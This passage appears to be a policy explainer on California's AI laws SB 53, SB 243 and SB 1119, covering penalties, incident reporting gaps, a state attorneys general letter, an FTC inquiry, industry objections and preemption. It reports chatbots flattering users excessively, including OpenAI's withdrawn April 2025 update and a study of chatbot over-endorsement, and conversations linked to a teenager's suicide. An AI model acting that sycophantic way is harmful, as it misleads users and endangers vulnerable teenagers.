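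Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the framework must cover matters such as cybersecurity and incident response, and that companies must review it every year. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only against large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, equal to about 22 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the rate it reported in March 2026.

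SB 1119's penalties grow with the number of children affected. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could therefore cost $500 million.

### Two events under the three laws

Suppose that in August 2027, after SB 1119's main duties take effect, a company releases an update that makes its chatbot flatter users, like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. That month, a 16-year-old dies by suicide after months of conversations with the chatbot.

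| Law | Flattering update | Suicide of a 16-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | No report | Any crisis referrals count toward the 2027 total, which the company sends to the Office of Suicide Prevention in 2028 |
| SB 1119 | Possibly a risk assessment before release, but no incident report | Notice to a parent as soon as practicable, if the company knows of the death and its link to the conversations |
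| SB 53 | Possibly a public report on the model at release, but no incident report | No report |

SB 1119 requires a risk assessment for the update only if it is a "substantial modification", meaning one that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. A company that expects an update to be subtle might therefore skip the assessment, which is also a weakness of the EU's rule on critical changes. Prosecutors could sue if the company did not take reasonable measures against excessive flattery of children, but they would first have to learn about the problem from someone else. The state's channel for public complaints about companion chatbots does not have to open until January 2028.

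SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report would not have to cover flattery of users. Flattery is also not the kind of deception that counts as an incident, because it misleads users rather than the developer.

SB 243's referral count could be misleading. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each of those had been a formal crisis notification, his conversations would have added more than 100 to the company's total, but the report would not have shown that he died by suicide.

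SB 1119 would require the company to keep any conversations that indicate self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, which would help a family bring a lawsuit. The bill would also require the company to notify a parent after a death, but this is less useful because the company will often have learned of the death from the parents. Neither requirement would apply if the person who died was an adult, as in most of the early lawsuits against OpenAI.

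### Harms that neither reporting system covers

SB 53's "single incident" requirement excludes harm that is widespread but scattered. If a fault led to the death of one in ten million users each week, a service with 1.2 billion weekly users would have 120 deaths a week. That is more than twice the law's threshold of 50, but if each death counted as a separate incident, the company would not have to report any of them.

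The company might not have to report the deaths even if the state treated them all as one incident caused by one faulty update. The deaths would have to result from conduct SB 53 lists, and California treats encouraging suicide as a different crime from murder. The attack at Tumbler Ridge, in which eight people died and 27 were injured, would have too few casualties to meet the threshold.

The gap exists partly because lawmakers wrote SB 53 for disasters such as biological attacks and SB 243 for individual conversations. A third kind of report could cover incidents that fall between these two categories. For example, companies could be required to tell a state agency within 15 days when they withdraw a model for safety reasons or receive credible evidence that a chatbot's replies encouraged a death. The EU's code of practice already sets a ten-day deadline for reporting deaths.

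### What other authorities have asked companies to do

In a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, 42 state attorneys general asked for something much closer to ordinary incident response. The letter is dated December 9, 2025, and became public the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. It concerns "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and contains 16 demands, which the Assembly committee's analysis lists.

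The attorneys general wanted companies to test for such outputs before release and to recall a product if they could not stop the outputs. They also wanted companies to log incidents publicly, set response times (for example, 24 hours for high-risk outputs), and directly notify users who had been exposed. To address the causes of incidents, they wanted companies to keep revenue goals out of safety decisions and link leaders' performance reviews to safety.

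The public log, response times and notices resemble how companies handle data breaches. For the April 2025 update, they would have required OpenAI to tell up to 500 million people that their chatbot had been flattering them. Notices in the app would have cost little and might have led some users to reconsider advice they had received that weekend. But flattery is a matter of degree, while a company can usually establish whether a stolen file contained someone's password. The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so it is unclear when the notices should have stopped.

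The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to these safeguards by January 16, 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General* (2025). The letter, which was not a binding order, warned that chatbot outputs might break existing laws. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) mentions laws against encouraging crimes and against giving mental health advice without a license.

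The letter had some influence in California, where the committee used it to explain the need for SB 1119 and marked the demands that the bill would address. For children, the final law includes versions of several of these demands, such as risk assessments before release and independent audits. It omits the public incident log and the direct notices to users.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had begun its own inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, without accusing any company of breaking the law.

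The orders could produce the data that California's reports lack, such as how often each company's safeguards fail. But this kind of study can take years. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions, and it published its report in September 2024.

### The industry's objections

A group of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless lawmakers changed it. The group argued that audits under European law were expensive and led to continuous auditing. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said yearly assessments and audits would burden small companies disproportionately. Lawmakers accepted much of this criticism, as a comparison of the June 2026 draft with the final law shows.

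| Provision | June 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Independent audit | Every year | Every two years, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots |
| Alert to a linked parent | Within 12 hours | As soon as practicable, or direct access to a crisis line instead |
| Outside researchers | Access to anonymized audit data | No access |
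| Punitive damages | Available | Not available |

Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032. This reasonably answers the objection about cost, but like the EU's user threshold, it probably exempts many specialist companion apps, which can be more dangerous per user than ChatGPT. Small companies must still follow the rules on risk assessments, default settings and harmful replies, but no independent auditor will check that they do.

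TechNet also objected that lawmakers were adding requirements before anyone knew whether SB 243 worked. The first annual reports were not due until July 2027. This argument is weaker because the count of referrals in those reports can't show whether the law worked.

Companies also complain about conflicting rules. TechNet pointed out that SB 243 and the draft of SB 1119 set different requirements for reminding the same teenager that a chatbot is AI. Lawmakers resolved that conflict by deleting the older rule. Conflicts among states are harder to resolve, since no state can change another's law. However, Eichen and Leong found that largely the same age-check methods should satisfy both California and Colorado.

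#### Whether limits on a chatbot's replies restrict speech

The American Innovators Network argued that the draft's ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too vague to follow and might violate the First Amendment. The final law instead refers to praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". This is clearer, but someone still has to decide how much praise is proportionate when, for example, a teenager shares a poem. A company could compare its chatbot's replies with people's, as Cheng and colleagues did in a study the committee cites. They found that chatbots endorsed users' behavior 49% more often than humans did.

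The committee's staff argued that an AI system has no free speech rights. They relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett suggested that the Constitution may give less protection to automated decisions that are further removed from a human's choice. On this view, a chatbot reply that no employee wrote or foresaw may not count as anyone's expression.

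But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the staff also cite, notes that restricting AI speech may still violate people's rights, since users may have a right to receive information. Eugene Volokh and other scholars add that when a few people carefully shape a model's output to reflect their views, the output may count as their speech. Emphasizing its control over ChatGPT's personality therefore strengthens OpenAI's claim that the replies are protected speech, but also makes it harder for the company to describe dangerous flattery as an accident.

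California's requirements to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to report a number to the state restrict very little, so they are easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than its rules about what a chatbot may write to a teenager. Still, the committee's staff argue that the rules about teenagers cover conduct that could make a human adult legally liable.

### Federal power over state laws

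Technology companies have asked for one national standard instead of many state laws. But in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed officials to draft a national law that would override them. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. That requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

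The order also told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. SB 1119 would probably fall within that exception, but SB 53 would not. SB 243's suicide protocol is harder to classify because it also protects adults. SB 243 was still in force when California amended it in September 2026, nine months after the order.

A federal law could be stricter than California's. In *Examining California's new tech-related laws*, the Reason Foundation says that the GUARD Act, proposed by Senator Josh Hawley, would amount to a ban on chatbot use by minors. The foundation prefers SB 243 as more workable.

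SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California's Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would also violate California law. The federal standard would not need to require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports even while its law remained in force.
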